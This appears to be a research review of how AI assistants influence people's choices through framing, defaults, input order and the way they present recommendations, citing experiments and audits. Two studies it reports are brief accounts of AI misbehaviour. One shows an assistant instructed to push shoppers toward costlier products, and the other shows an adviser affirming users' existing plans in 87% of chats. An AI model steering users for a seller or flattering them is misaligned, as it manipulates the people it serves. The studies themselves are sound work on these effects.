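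Even in the labelled group, 60% said no when asked whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Some of them may have seen the label but thought the advice was fair. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people registered the label without applying it to what the chatbot said.

### Whether people stood by their choice

In Salant and Siegel's theory, a frame makes an option attractive only temporarily, so people should regret some of these choices. As a quick check, the experiment let participants keep the book they had chosen or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the five groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuading models created real conviction.

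Most participants also seem to have cared little about the book they picked. Books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, yet nearly two-thirds of participants gave theirs up for $1. In a pilot, almost everyone took the cash when offered $2. Order and padding affect people with weak preferences most, so the 34.4-point figure may overstate how much the same persuasion would affect someone choosing a $35 monthly contract, let alone someone deciding on a knee operation.

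Participants then learned which books had been sponsored and what the experiment was about, and could change their minds. In the persuasion group, 26 of the roughly 150 people who had kept their book switched to the dollar, and 5 switched the other way. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups. It fell by 3.2 points with placement in the chat and by 1.2 points with search, though the change with search was not significant. Some people evidently valued a book less once they knew why the assistant had praised it. But nobody had read the book yet, so the experiment could not measure regret that comes from using a product.

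### A summary before or after the reviews

An assistant also orders the information about a single option, such as whether its verdict comes before or after the evidence. Amazon, for example, puts an AI-written summary above its customer reviews. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested that arrangement with 278 people, who imagined buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend.

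Participants first saw the seller's description of a product. Half then read the AI summary followed by four reviews, and the other half read the reviews first. Everyone rated the product on a five-point scale after each step. The researchers rewrote each real summary by hand into a positive and a negative version that covered the same features, so "easy to use" in one became "difficult to use" in the other.

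The paper's estimates imply the following average shifts in people's attitude towards the summary's verdict, in points on the five-point scale.

| Summary | Read before the reviews | Read after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.48 | 0.62 |
| Positive | 0.30 | 0.16 |

The summary had about twice the effect when people read it first, whether it was positive or negative. Reviews had about the same effect in either position. Negative summaries had much larger effects than positive ones, perhaps partly because the seller's description had already given people a good opinion, which left little room for improvement. The rewritten negative summaries were also harsher than the restrained ones Amazon usually displays.

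Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to anchoring, in which the first piece of information sets a starting point that later information only partly shifts. But people may also be judging reasonably that a summary adds little once they have read four reviews, whereas reviews add detail to a summary they have already read. The experiment does not show which explanation is correct.

It is also unclear whether the order affected people's final ratings, because the analysis measured the change immediately after each source and did not compare final ratings between the two orders. Reviews changed people's ratings more when they contradicted the summary, so they may have undone part of the first impression. On a real shopping page, though, many users would never reach the reviews.

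Participants were poor judges of what had influenced them. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it changed their rating more than the reviews did in about 27%. Asking users which part of an answer persuaded them would therefore be an unreliable way to measure each part's effect. Participants rated one product at a time, so the ratings cannot be converted into steering effects. They do suggest that an assistant could damage Arrow more by opening with "Arrow is unreliable" and then giving the figures than by giving the figures first.

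### Defaults and framing in a chatbot dialogue

Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, tested whether classic default and framing effects still appear when a chatbot asks the question. In one study, 1,100 people faced three problems in which one option could be the status quo, the arrangement already in place, and in another, 548 people faced three framing problems. Before the problem, the chatbot asked either simple yes-or-no questions or demanding ones that made people compare several options and memorise details.

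The results are in Cohen's *h*, a standardised difference between two shares. When the shares are near 50%, an *h* of 0.2 is about 10 percentage points, 0.5 about 25 and 0.8 about 39. When the shares are closer to 0% or 100%, the same *h* is fewer points. Asterisks mark significant effects.

| Problem | What differed between versions | After simple questions | After demanding questions |
|---|---|---|---|
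| Road safety budget | Which split is already in force | 0.78* | 0.79* |
| Teaching job | Which college already employs the person | 0.46* | 0.58* |
| Inherited money | Which company it is already invested in | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Choice of restaurant | Distance in miles or in minutes | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| People trapped in a tunnel | Lives saved or lives lost | 0.21 | 0.73* |
| Car or public transport | With or without a note on emissions | 0.23 | 0.57* |

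The status quo had a large effect in the budget and job problems, corresponding to at most 38 points for the budget and 23 to 28 for the job. This is in the same range as the older results on defaults. The investment problem showed almost no effect. Participants read that taxes and fees for changing the investment were insignificant, which removed one good reason to keep it as it was. The original investment study, published in 1988, did not find a significant effect either.

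These problems all differ from an assistant saying "my pick is Birch", because the chatbot asked people what they would do and recommended nothing. In the job problem, the status quo was the participant's own position, and leaving a job has downsides that passing over a recommended phone plan does not. The study shows that defaults still influence choices when a chatbot asks the question, but it doesn't measure how much an assistant's endorsement would add.

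The restaurant problem is the only one that tests attribute framing. In one version, participants chose between a restaurant rated 6 out of 10 that was 5 miles away by bus and one rated 7 out of 10 that was 9 miles away. The other version gave the same journeys as 12 and 22 minutes, and both versions stated the speed of the bus. Pilli and Nallur report no significant effect, but the result after simple questions is ambiguous because the confidence interval (0.09 to 0.49) excludes zero while the reported p-value (0.158) is not significant. Changing the unit is also a milder change of framing than switching from calls completed to calls dropped, because neither miles nor minutes makes a restaurant sound bad. This result is therefore weak evidence against framing effects in assistants' answers.

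Mentally demanding questions strengthened the effects in the tunnel and transport problems. The tunnel problem, a choice between a certainty and a gamble, is the clearer evidence, because one version of the transport problem added a note about the emissions people could avoid by giving up their car, and so tested extra information as well as framing. The note's figures were also inconsistent, since 9 kg a day is about 3,300 kg a year, not more than 21,700 kg. If tired users are easier to influence, an assistant could increase its effect on a choice by asking many questions before presenting the options. But mental effort made no difference to the status quo effects, so this would not apply to every way of steering a choice.

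An assistant's voice may also influence choices. Pilli and Nallur describe a 2024 experiment by Mateusz Dubiel and colleagues in which more lifelike synthetic voices seemed more credible and affected people's choices through cues such as pitch and pace. A transcript would not show these cues, because a spoken assistant can change its tone without changing its words.

### Spending more with a shopping assistant

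The experiments so far used either sponsored books or imaginary purchases. In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) compared what people spent when they shopped with ordinary search, ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products. The 265 participants each had €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and could keep whatever they did not spend.

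People spent more with the AI assistants than with search. The increase was largest with the steering version, at more than €1 on average, or about 7% of the budget. The products they bought did not have noticeably higher ratings on Amazon. Ratings are a rough measure of quality, since buyers may judge a €14 T-shirt by a higher standard than a €9 one.

Zac and Gal name two causes. The assistants showed people more established brands, whereas Amazon's search favours best-sellers, and the steering version used slightly more positive and emotional language. It asked one shopper who wanted a black T-shirt, "why not invest just a bit more". But the experiment changed both the products shown and the wording, so the extra euro cannot be attributed to steering. If people saw only more expensive shirts, they would have spent more however the assistant described them.

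To separate the causes, researchers could show every shopper the same shirts and vary only the descriptions. They would also need more participants. Four equal groups from 265 participants would have about 66 people each, which is enough to detect a large difference in spending but not to estimate how much of it came from each of the two causes.

### Advice that did not change donations

Using an assistant does not always change a decision. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The lottery was real, and the winner's decision would be carried out.

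People gave an average of £25.80 after advice from the AI, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences was statistically significant. People gave £4.60 less with AI advice than with no advice, with an approximate 95% interval from £10 less to £1 more, so the AI may have had no effect or may have cut donations by as much as a third. The paper's own Bayesian analysis found only weak evidence that the true difference is zero.

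The difference may be small mainly because the AI was not steering people towards any particular choice. Its instructions described the decision and asked it to stay on topic, but gave it no goal for the donation. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90. But when the same model was asked directly what to do with the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation it moved towards the user's view, and it affirmed what the user planned to do in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers. A model's answer to a direct question is therefore a poor guide to the advice it will give someone who has already expressed a preference.

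The design may also have reduced the effect of advice. People in the two advice groups stated a provisional amount before the chat, and that amount strongly predicted their final one. They may have been reluctant to change a figure they had already written down.

An average can also hide changes in individual decisions. After talking to the AI, one person cut their donation by £96 and another by £73. If an adviser encourages generous people to give more and cautious people to give less, the average can stay the same even though the conversations influence many decisions.

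The donation experiment also shows why ratings of an adviser are a poor substitute for measuring people's choices. The AI wrote 525 words per conversation, eight times as many as the human advisers, and people rated it as much more trustworthy and convincing, but donations did not differ detectably between the AI and human advisers. In the shopping experiment, Zac and Gal report that people who used AI trusted it less than others trusted ordinary search, yet spent more.

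Giving advice a consistent direction seems to matter more than whether people like the adviser. Maier and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Margarita Leib and co-authors in which advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether a person or an AI had written it. The e-book assistants had an equally clear direction, because their instructions named the books to promote. The donation adviser had none, so its result applies better to an assistant with no stake in the outcome than to one that earns a commission.

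## Audits of how input order changes a model's recommendation

Even without a commercial incentive, an assistant can favour an option because of the order in which it receives the options. Researchers test for this with a permutation audit, in which they give a model the same options many times, change only their order, and record which one it picks.

### Separating preference from position

Suppose a model must recommend either Arrow or Birch. An auditor asks the question many times, half with Arrow listed first and half with Birch listed first, and records the share of answers that recommend Arrow in each order. The average of the two shares measures the model's preference for Arrow. The difference between them, called the order gap here, measures the effect of position. The figures below are invented.

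| Model | Picks Arrow when it is first | Picks Arrow when it is second | Average | Order gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers Arrow, ignores order | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Prefers Arrow, leans towards first place | 95% | 65% | 80% | 30 points |
| Picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Always takes the first plan | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100 points |

The last two models have the same average, so an auditor who reported only that figure would call both indifferent between the options, even though order has no effect on one model's answer and completely determines the other's.

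Position can also partly hide a model's real preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examines experiments in which models chose between texts written by people and by models. When Llama 3.1 70B chose between human-written product descriptions and ones it had written itself, position decided 72% of its choices. It picked its own descriptions 63% of the time overall, but 83% of the time in pairs where it gave the same answer in both orders.

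A large order gap can mean either that the model has no preference and uses position to break a tie, or that position overrides a preference it does have. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) separates the two explanations by changing the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are.

To adapt their illustration to phone plans, suppose a model scores Arrow at 5 and Birch at 5.1, then adds 0.2 to whichever is listed first. Without randomness, it always picks the first plan, because 5.2 beats 5.1 and 5.3 beats 5. If a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 is also added to the first plan's score, Arrow wins 62.5% of the time when listed first, and Birch wins 87.5% of the time when listed first. Averaged over both orders, Birch wins 62.5% of the time, which reveals the preference for Birch that the position bonus had hidden.

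Yin and colleagues tested the effect of order on GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B by having them choose paint colours for a child's room. The test used four levels of quality, giving twelve combinations of model and level. At temperature zero, the models picked the same position at least 98% of the time in all twelve. At a higher temperature, eight combinations showed a significant preference for one colour. In those eight, half the time order led the model to the colour it otherwise chose less often, so order affected more than choices between equally preferred colours.

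### Options that clearly differ

An option's position has a small average effect on a model's recommendation when the model has plenty of other information. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) asked twelve models to recommend one of five invented hotels to a business traveller, a family on a budget or a couple who cared about sustainability. They randomized each hotel's price, guest rating and five other attributes independently of its place in the list.

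The models recommended a hotel 2.1 percentage points less often when it was listed second instead of first, and 3.7 points less often when it was listed fifth. By comparison, a guest rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 raised the recommendation rate by 31.6 points.

On average, the twelve models favoured the hotel listed first over later ones by 2.9 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first hotel by about 26 points, which accounts for about 2.2 of the 2.9 points if each model counts equally. The other eleven models, which range from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small models such as Llama 3.2 3B, averaged less than 1 point, and most were nearly neutral. However, with about 3,000 choices per model, the audit could reliably detect only effects of about 3 points or more, so it may have missed small biases in individual models.

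The models also had to explain their recommendations. At most 0.7% of the explanations mentioned a hotel's place in the list, so asking an assistant why it chose a hotel is unlikely to reveal that the order affected its choice.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, an earlier shopping audit, found much larger effects, though its products also differed from each other. Agents saw eight products in two rows of four. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude the two middle columns and Gemini the right. A product that Claude chose 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner would be chosen about five times as often in the middle of the top row. Moving it to the top left corner instead would produce only about half that increase.

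Strong position effects remained when the agents received the products as a plain ranked list instead of a screenshot, so page layout was not the only cause. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, so audit results for one version of a model may not hold after an update.

### Options with little to separate them

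Order influences a model's choice far more when the descriptions give it no basis for choosing. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, studied agents that choose software tools, such as a weather service, from a directory where each provider writes its own description. Given two plain listings, DeepSeek-V3 and several OpenAI models chose the first in 80% to 97% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second, choosing the first in only 21% of trials.

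That comparison was exploratory, but Wang then ran a preregistered study, fixing the analysis before collecting data. With identical listings, both GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini had an order gap of 72 points. The table shows how nano's gap changed with the information in the listings. A positive number means nano favoured the first listing.

| Difference between the two tools | Order gap |
|---|---|
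| None, the listings are identical | 72 points |
| Equivalent descriptions without praise | 47 points |
| One tool does not cover the region or language needed | 0 points |
| One tool is praised, but its numerical limit is too low for the task | −71 points |

Nano never picked a tool with the wrong coverage, regardless of the order. But when a listing combined praise with a numerical limit that was too low, such as 3 recipients for an email to 120 people, nano strongly favoured whichever tool was listed second. It chose the capable tool 49% of the time on average, which looks like guessing, but the order gap of −71 points implies a rate of about 14% when that tool came first and 85% when it came second.

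Favourable wording can outweigh position. When Wang added four kinds of praise to the second listing, nano picked it 98% of the time, compared with 76% for a plain listing in first place. For mini, praise in second place was about as effective as a plain listing in first place. Wang did not preregister these comparisons or the breakdown in the table.

The largest shifts come from lists of a customer's orders or flight bookings. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) gave AI customer-service agents 40 tasks in which the agents could open either of two listed records first, then reversed the list without changing the records. Without guidance on where to start, the agents became 63 to 98 percentage points less likely to start with the record that had originally been listed first. In the retail tasks, the rate at which GPT-5.6 Luna started with that record fell from 96.7% to 0%, GPT-5.4-mini's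 rate fell from 68.3% to 5%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 85% to 3.3%.

These differences of 63 to 98 points show which record the agents opened first, not bias in a recommendation. Both records were useful, the agent could read them in either order, and starting at the top of a list is sensible. When the instructions named a record to open first, the agents almost always complied, and switching the named record changed their choice by 97 to 100 points in both list orders.

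### Bias that changes direction

Whether a model favours the first or second option can depend on how good the options are. Yin and colleagues sorted their paint colours and a set of CVs into four levels of quality and had each model compare options from the same level. All three models tended to favour the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. The level at which this preference switched depended on the model. For CVs, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku favoured the first candidate only at the top level, whereas Llama 3 8B did so at the top two.

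With three options, some models favoured the middle one. At temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle colour from the second-lowest level, and Claude 3 Haiku chose the middle colour from the lowest level 83% of the time.

These percentages are higher than one would see with ordinary options, because the researchers selected pairs in which neither colour won consistently. The models are also old. But because the bias reverses between good and poor options, an audit that mixed the two could find no overall bias in a model that has a strong bias within each group.

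Averaging across models can have the same effect. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, the share of choices that went to the first option ranged from 10.9% for GPT-3.5 judging film summaries to 92.3% for Llama 3.1 70B judging product descriptions. Those two runs average close to 50%.

### What first place is worth in money

*A Cue's Hidden Price* measures a cue's influence as a price. The auditors add the cue, a sentence, to one of two similar products and raise that product's price until the model picks it half the time, averaged over both orders of the products. The premium at that point is the cue's price equivalent.

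This method distinguishes cues that look equally strong when prices are equal. At equal prices, GPT-4o almost always chose the headphones whose description included either a strong popularity claim or a neutral fact. But it would accept a 12.9% higher price for the popularity claim, "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers", and only a 2% higher price for the neutral fact. Attribute framing had a larger effect than either. GPT-4o would accept a 22.3% higher price for a product that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" over one that "1 out of 10 buyers returns".

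A cue also had a larger effect when the product came first. The popularity claim had a price equivalent of 16.2% when the product came first and 10.1% when it came second. For "Only a few left in stock", the figures were 6.1% and 0.9%.

Models favored the first product even without a cue. Price-sensitive models chose it at a premium of at most 3.2%, while GPT-4o mini accepted a premium of up to 14%. Amazon's Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B still chose the first product at premiums above 80%. Llama chose the first option in about 97% of trials.

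A large price equivalent may reflect indifference to price instead of a strong position bias, because it is roughly the strength of the cue divided by the model's sensitivity to price. If first place adds 6 units to a product's score and each 1% of extra price removes 3, first place offsets a 2% higher price. If each 1% removes only half a unit, the same bias offsets a 12% higher price. Nova Micro chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when it cost 10% more, so its high price equivalent is weak evidence of a strong position bias.

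In the hotel audit, raising the price by $120 a night made the models 30 points less likely to recommend a hotel, or 0.25 points per dollar. Being listed first added 2.9 points, so it was worth about $12 a night. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but only a 17% increase for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

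### Source labels against position

The way sources are labelled may also affect a model's choice. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, tested this with Gemma 4-e4b, a small Google model. The model read two short documents that recommended different answers, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and had to choose one answer. In the main test, the wording presented one document as an older official guideline and the other as a recent team update. Fitch calls this source framing, which differs from attribute framing because it describes where a claim comes from.

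Swapping only the order of the documents would not separate the effect of the labels from any bias towards the word "Waterfall", so Fitch also swapped which document recommended which word. The scores in the last column below are invented, and a positive score means the model leans towards "Waterfall".

| First document | Second document | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline: Agile | Update: Waterfall | 1.2 |
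| Update: Waterfall | Guideline: Agile | 1.8 |
| Guideline: Waterfall | Update: Agile | −0.2 |
| Update: Agile | Guideline: Waterfall | −0.8 |

The average score is 1.5 when the update recommends Waterfall and −0.5 when the guideline does. Half the difference, 1.0, is the effect of the labels. Waterfall averages 0.8 when it comes first and 0.2 when it comes second, and half that difference, 0.3, is the effect of position, in favour of the first document. The average of all four scores, 0.5, is the model's bias toward the word itself. An auditor who ran only the first two versions would have estimated the effect of the labels at 1.5.

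In the real experiment, source framing had about four times the effect of position (1.054 versus 0.265 in natural log-odds). For a model that is otherwise evenly split, changing the framing would shift its choices by about 48 percentage points, and changing the order would shift them by about 13.

The ratio is specific to that test. Across ten versions of the prompt, the position effect ranged from 0.172 to 0.884, or about 9 to 42 points using the same conversion. The effect was largest when the two documents had neutral labels and identical wording apart from the answer. The experiment covered one model and 13 pairs of words from project management, so it is weak evidence about hotel or phone plan recommendations.

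### How a model's design could favour certain positions

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. One proposed cause of order effects is that, in each layer, a token can draw information only from itself and earlier tokens. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) shows mathematically that this rule concentrates influence at the start of a prompt as the number of layers grows.

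A three-token prompt can show how input order affects a recommendation. Suppose that the plans Arrow, Birch and Cedar are one token each and that every token gives equal weight to itself and everything before it. The model produces its answer from the last token, so each plan's influence on the answer depends on how much it contributes to that token.

| Simplified model | Arrow (first) | Birch (middle) | Cedar (last) |
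|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Two layers, each token keeping half of its previous content | 32% | 24% | 44% |

After one layer, the last token contains equal parts of all three plans. In the second layer it draws on tokens that already contain some of Arrow, so Arrow counts several times. For a long prompt with H layers, the paper derives the influence of a token at relative position x, where x runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end:

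influence = (ln(1/x))<sup>H−1</sup> / (H−1)!

With one layer, the influence is the same everywhere. With two or more, it grows without limit as x approaches 0.

Real models also carry each token's own content forward from layer to layer through residual connections. The last row of the table adds a simple version of these connections, and the middle plan then has the least influence. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues prove in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) that stronger residual connections shift influence towards recent tokens. Position encodings, which mark each token's position, do the same if they favour nearby tokens. When the researchers let the strength of the residual connections vary by layer, their predictions closely matched the measured influence of tokens in 30 combinations of model and dataset.

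The start of the prompt had less influence in other measurements. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) examined how models predict the next word of a short text. The influence of recent words grew steadily from layer to layer, while that of the earliest words was slight and diminished.

The options a model attends to most are not always the ones it chooses. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions with up to 160 possible answers, only one of them correct. With 80 answers, Llama 3.1 8B spread its attention fairly evenly over the list and Phi-4-mini paid more attention to the end, yet both mostly chose early answers. Llama also found the correct answer less often the later it appeared. Adding irrelevant text to the prompt did not reproduce the loss of accuracy that came with longer lists,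 which suggests that the difficulty comes partly from comparing many options.

A fixed feature of the design also cannot explain by itself why nano favours the first of two identical tools but the second in a harder comparison, so the content of the options must affect how the bias works.

### Labels and close calls

Some apparent position bias may come from the labels on the options. If a model tends to answer "A" and the first option is always labeled A, a bias toward the letter looks like a bias toward the first position. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) tested this by removing the letters and asking models to name the answer itself. The bias fell notably, and the remaining bias varied irregularly between models and tasks.

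*When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) found the two causes harder to separate. Replacing the letters with rare symbols and shuffling them changed the models' biases unpredictably. By contrast, Lin and colleagues found that the preference for early answers persisted when they reversed the numbering, so labels are unlikely to explain it.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, models had to reply "Left" or "Right", and the left product always came first. The paper's estimates of the effect of being listed first could therefore include a preference for the word "Left". Baig and colleagues avoided this particular problem by having models name the hotel.

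Another explanation is that order matters only when the options are close. In the example from Yin and colleagues, a bonus of 0.2 for first place changes the answer only if the options' scores differ by less than 0.2. This fits the results for tools, where the order gap disappeared when one tool had the wrong coverage. In Rubinstein and Salant's theory, order likewise breaks ties between options that people find equally acceptable.

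Weak evidence does not always produce a strong position bias. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), language models chose among song titles listed in random order, with little information to distinguish them. Most models spread their choices almost evenly across the positions. When neither people nor models could see others' choices, people showed a stronger position bias. Position can therefore influence a choice between closely matched options, but the size of the effect depends on the model and the task.

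### From the model's pick to the user's choice

None of these audits shows what a user would choose after reading the model's answer. Most require the model to name a single option, whereas an assistant often presents several and lets the user decide. The audits also don't measure whether the model describes the first candidate at greater length or with more confidence.

As a rough estimate, suppose that input order affects users' choices only by changing which hotel the assistant recommends, and that a recommendation makes a user 14 points more likely to choose a hotel, about half the average effect of switching between opposite defaults. If first place in the input makes the assistant 3 points more likely to recommend a hotel, it raises the hotel's share of users' choices by about 0.4 points (0.03 × 14). With Gemini 2.0 Flash's 26-point bias, the increase would be about 3.6 points. If the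 assistant books the hotel without asking, first place would raise the hotel's share of bookings by the full 3 or 26 points.

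## Studies of how deployed assistants present options

Most audits of input order send a model an artificial list through a developer interface. People who ask ChatGPT or Google for shopping advice use a finished product, in which the company has chosen the model and the search tools. Researchers have to collect answers from the product itself to learn which steering channels these people encounter.

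### Personal picks and "best" labels

In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search 117 shopping questions in September 2026. The questions came from public records of real chatbot conversations, and the researchers kept the original wording and spelling. They asked each question three times from the Netherlands, without logging in to ChatGPT or Gemini. On Google Search, they studied AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that appear with many search results.

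Of the 836 answers they analysed, 700 recommended at least one product or brand. The table shows how those 700 presented their recommendations.

| What the answer does | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a preference in the first person | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Calls a product the best, overall or in a category | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Groups products by category | 71% | 65% | 44% |
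| Asks a clarifying question | 82% | 94% | 97% |

ChatGPT's shopping answers routinely present one option much like a default, using a first-person preference such as "my pick would be". Google's answers rarely do this. Asked which phone has the best camera, ChatGPT picked the iPhone 17 Pro Max, while Google's AI Overview described the Oppo Find X9 Ultra as "widely rated as the best overall camera phone". Both answers favour one phone, but ChatGPT presents the choice as its own judgement and the AI Overview presents it as a general opinion. The audit does not show which wording users are more likely to follow.

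An answer can label several phones "best" by category, such as the best cheap phone, the best camera phone and the best phone for battery life. It counts towards the 73% just as an answer with one overall winner does.

A language model labelled the answers, and the researchers compared a sample of its labels with human ones. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the labels scored 0.78 for first-person preferences and 0.70 for "best" labels. Labelling errors could not plausibly explain a gap as large as the one between 79% and 7%, but labelling errors or chance could explain the 5-point gap between Gemini and AI Overviews on "best" labels. Agreement was only 0.44 on whether an answer gave a main recommendation followed by alternatives, and the paper reports no results for that feature. It also gives no figures for attribute framing, tone or the length of each description.

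### The same question asked again

The assistants often presented options differently when the researchers asked the same question again about two hours later. For 27% to 40% of questions, depending on the assistant, some of the three answers called a product the best and others did not. First-person preferences appeared in some answers but not others for 21% of questions in ChatGPT, 15% in Gemini and 5% in AI Overviews.

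For 21% of questions, ChatGPT's three answers differed in whether they contained a pick. If every answer had the same chance *p* of containing one, that share would be 3*p*(1 − *p*), or about 50% with *p* at 0.79. Some questions must therefore get a pick nearly every time and others rarely. For Gemini, the same calculation gives 20%, much closer to the observed 15%, so its few picks are less concentrated on particular questions.

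The recommended products changed even more. ChatGPT offers a pick fairly consistently, but it may pick a different product when asked the same question again. If two of its answers each named five products, they would share about 1.5 at the measured overlap, compared with 2.2 for Gemini and 3 for AI Overviews. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the count treats "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

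### From exposure to effect

The audit measures how many answers contain a channel. The average effect on users' choices also depends on what the channel does when it appears:

average effect = share of answers with the channel × effect when present

If a personal pick adds 14 percentage points to a product's share of choices, as in the earlier hotel estimate, picks would shift choices by about 11 points on average in ChatGPT (0.79 × 14) and 1 point in Gemini. The audit measured only how often each assistant makes a pick, not how users respond, and if users ignored picks, both effects would be zero. Gemini's answers could also still favour a product through order or wording, even though it rarely makes a pick.

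*Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) audits how often AI systems recommend particular brands. It treats competitive advantage as a separate outcome among consumers, which researchers can measure only with consumer data and a study design that varies what people see.

### Why developer interfaces are a poor substitute

A developer interface, or API, lets a program send questions directly to a model. Researchers like APIs because they can choose the model and its settings and send thousands of questions cheaply. Consumer products add components that the companies do not fully document, and ChatGPT does not show logged-out users which model is answering.

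Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues tested whether the product and the API cite the same websites. They sent each question to the API a fraction of a second after the product had answered it.

| Answers compared | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Product and product, same question repeated | 26.0% | 29.8% |
| API and API, same question repeated | 37.9% | 43.0% |
| Product and API, same question | 12.0% | 14.8% |

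Each figure is the average share of cited websites that two answers had in common. Answers vary anyway, so the first two rows show how much of the mismatch between the product and the API could be ordinary variation. Product answers overlapped with API answers only about half as much as they did with each other.

The cause is unclear, because the researchers chose API models that resembled those in the products but could not confirm that the ChatGPT models were the same. The comparison also covers only the sources cited, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT says "my pick" as often through the API as in the consumer product. The wording may also differ, because ChatGPT's API cited more manufacturers while its consumer product cited more technology reviews, and a model may describe a phone more favorably when it draws on a manufacturer's page.

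Even the product results apply only to certain users. The researchers started each ChatGPT and Gemini session with no history, but someone who logs in may get a different model and an assistant that remembers earlier conversations. They left out very specific questions and did not test Claude. They recovered an AI Overview from only 38% of searches.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a designation that requires independent audits and data access for researchers. An audit that used only the API could miss what European consumers see.

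### Brands that keep coming up

Individual answers vary, but the same names recur across many of them. For *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) put 2,070 questions on ten topics to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in March 2025. They varied the kind of user asking, from bargain hunters to technology enthusiasts. On average, a model's favourite brand or place in a topic was among its top five recommendations in 70% to 76% of answers. Samsung was in the top five in at least 91% of each model's smartphone answers, while no city was in the top five in more than about half of the answers about weekend trips.

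The rankings were also stable. When the researchers repeated the laptop questions five times, the correlations between rankings from different rounds were above 0.95, where 1 means the same order. This is consistent with the changing product lists in the newer audit, because two answers can recommend different phones that are both Samsung, and a ranking built from 207 questions averages out most of the variation between single answers. One user's list may be unpredictable even though the same brand gets far more exposure than its rivals over a million users. Such a pattern could fail the standard of balance across users even if no single answer looked unusual.

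It is harder to say whether the pattern is unfair, because a popular brand may be a good answer to many questions. The measure also combines whether a brand is listed with how high it appears, and only the second is steering by presentation. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026), a more recent test through APIs, added a description of the buyer to each question. The leading brands mostly stayed in the answers, but up to 75% of the mid-market ones changed.

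### Artificial intelligence at the top of the list

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for the five best investments, fields of study, careers or startup ideas, ranked from strongest to weakest. An AI-related option appeared in 75% of the lists overall. It appeared in nearly all the lists on fields of study and startups, 61% of those on careers and 41% of those on investments. In the lists that included AI, the highest AI entry had an average rank of 1.23.

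That average depends on how many entries in each list concern AI, so it doesn't by itself show a strong habit of putting AI first. If *k* of the five entries concern AI and the order is random, the highest AI entry has an average rank of 6/(*k* + 1), which is 3 for one AI entry, 2 for two and 1.2 for four. Lists of startup ideas in which four out of five involve AI would therefore average about 1.2 even in random order.

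AI also has no correct rank to compare their findings with, so Trabelsi and colleagues call the result prominence rather than bias. They always asked for the current "top", "best" or "most promising" options, and they cite other research showing that this wording makes models recommend AI more often. The models had no web search and had to leave out explanations and caveats, so their lists are shorter and less detailed than what a ChatGPT user would see.

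A second experiment in the paper provides better evidence of a bias. The researchers took pairs of similar jobs, one related to AI, and asked the models to estimate salaries after changing only the job title. The AI title raised the estimate by 10.2%, although the AI jobs in these pairs actually paid only 2.7% more. This is a factual error rather than an effect of presentation, but overestimating AI salaries could lead a model to rank AI careers first, and a user who sees only the ranking can't tell that it is based on a wrong estimate.

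### Advice that favours what already exists

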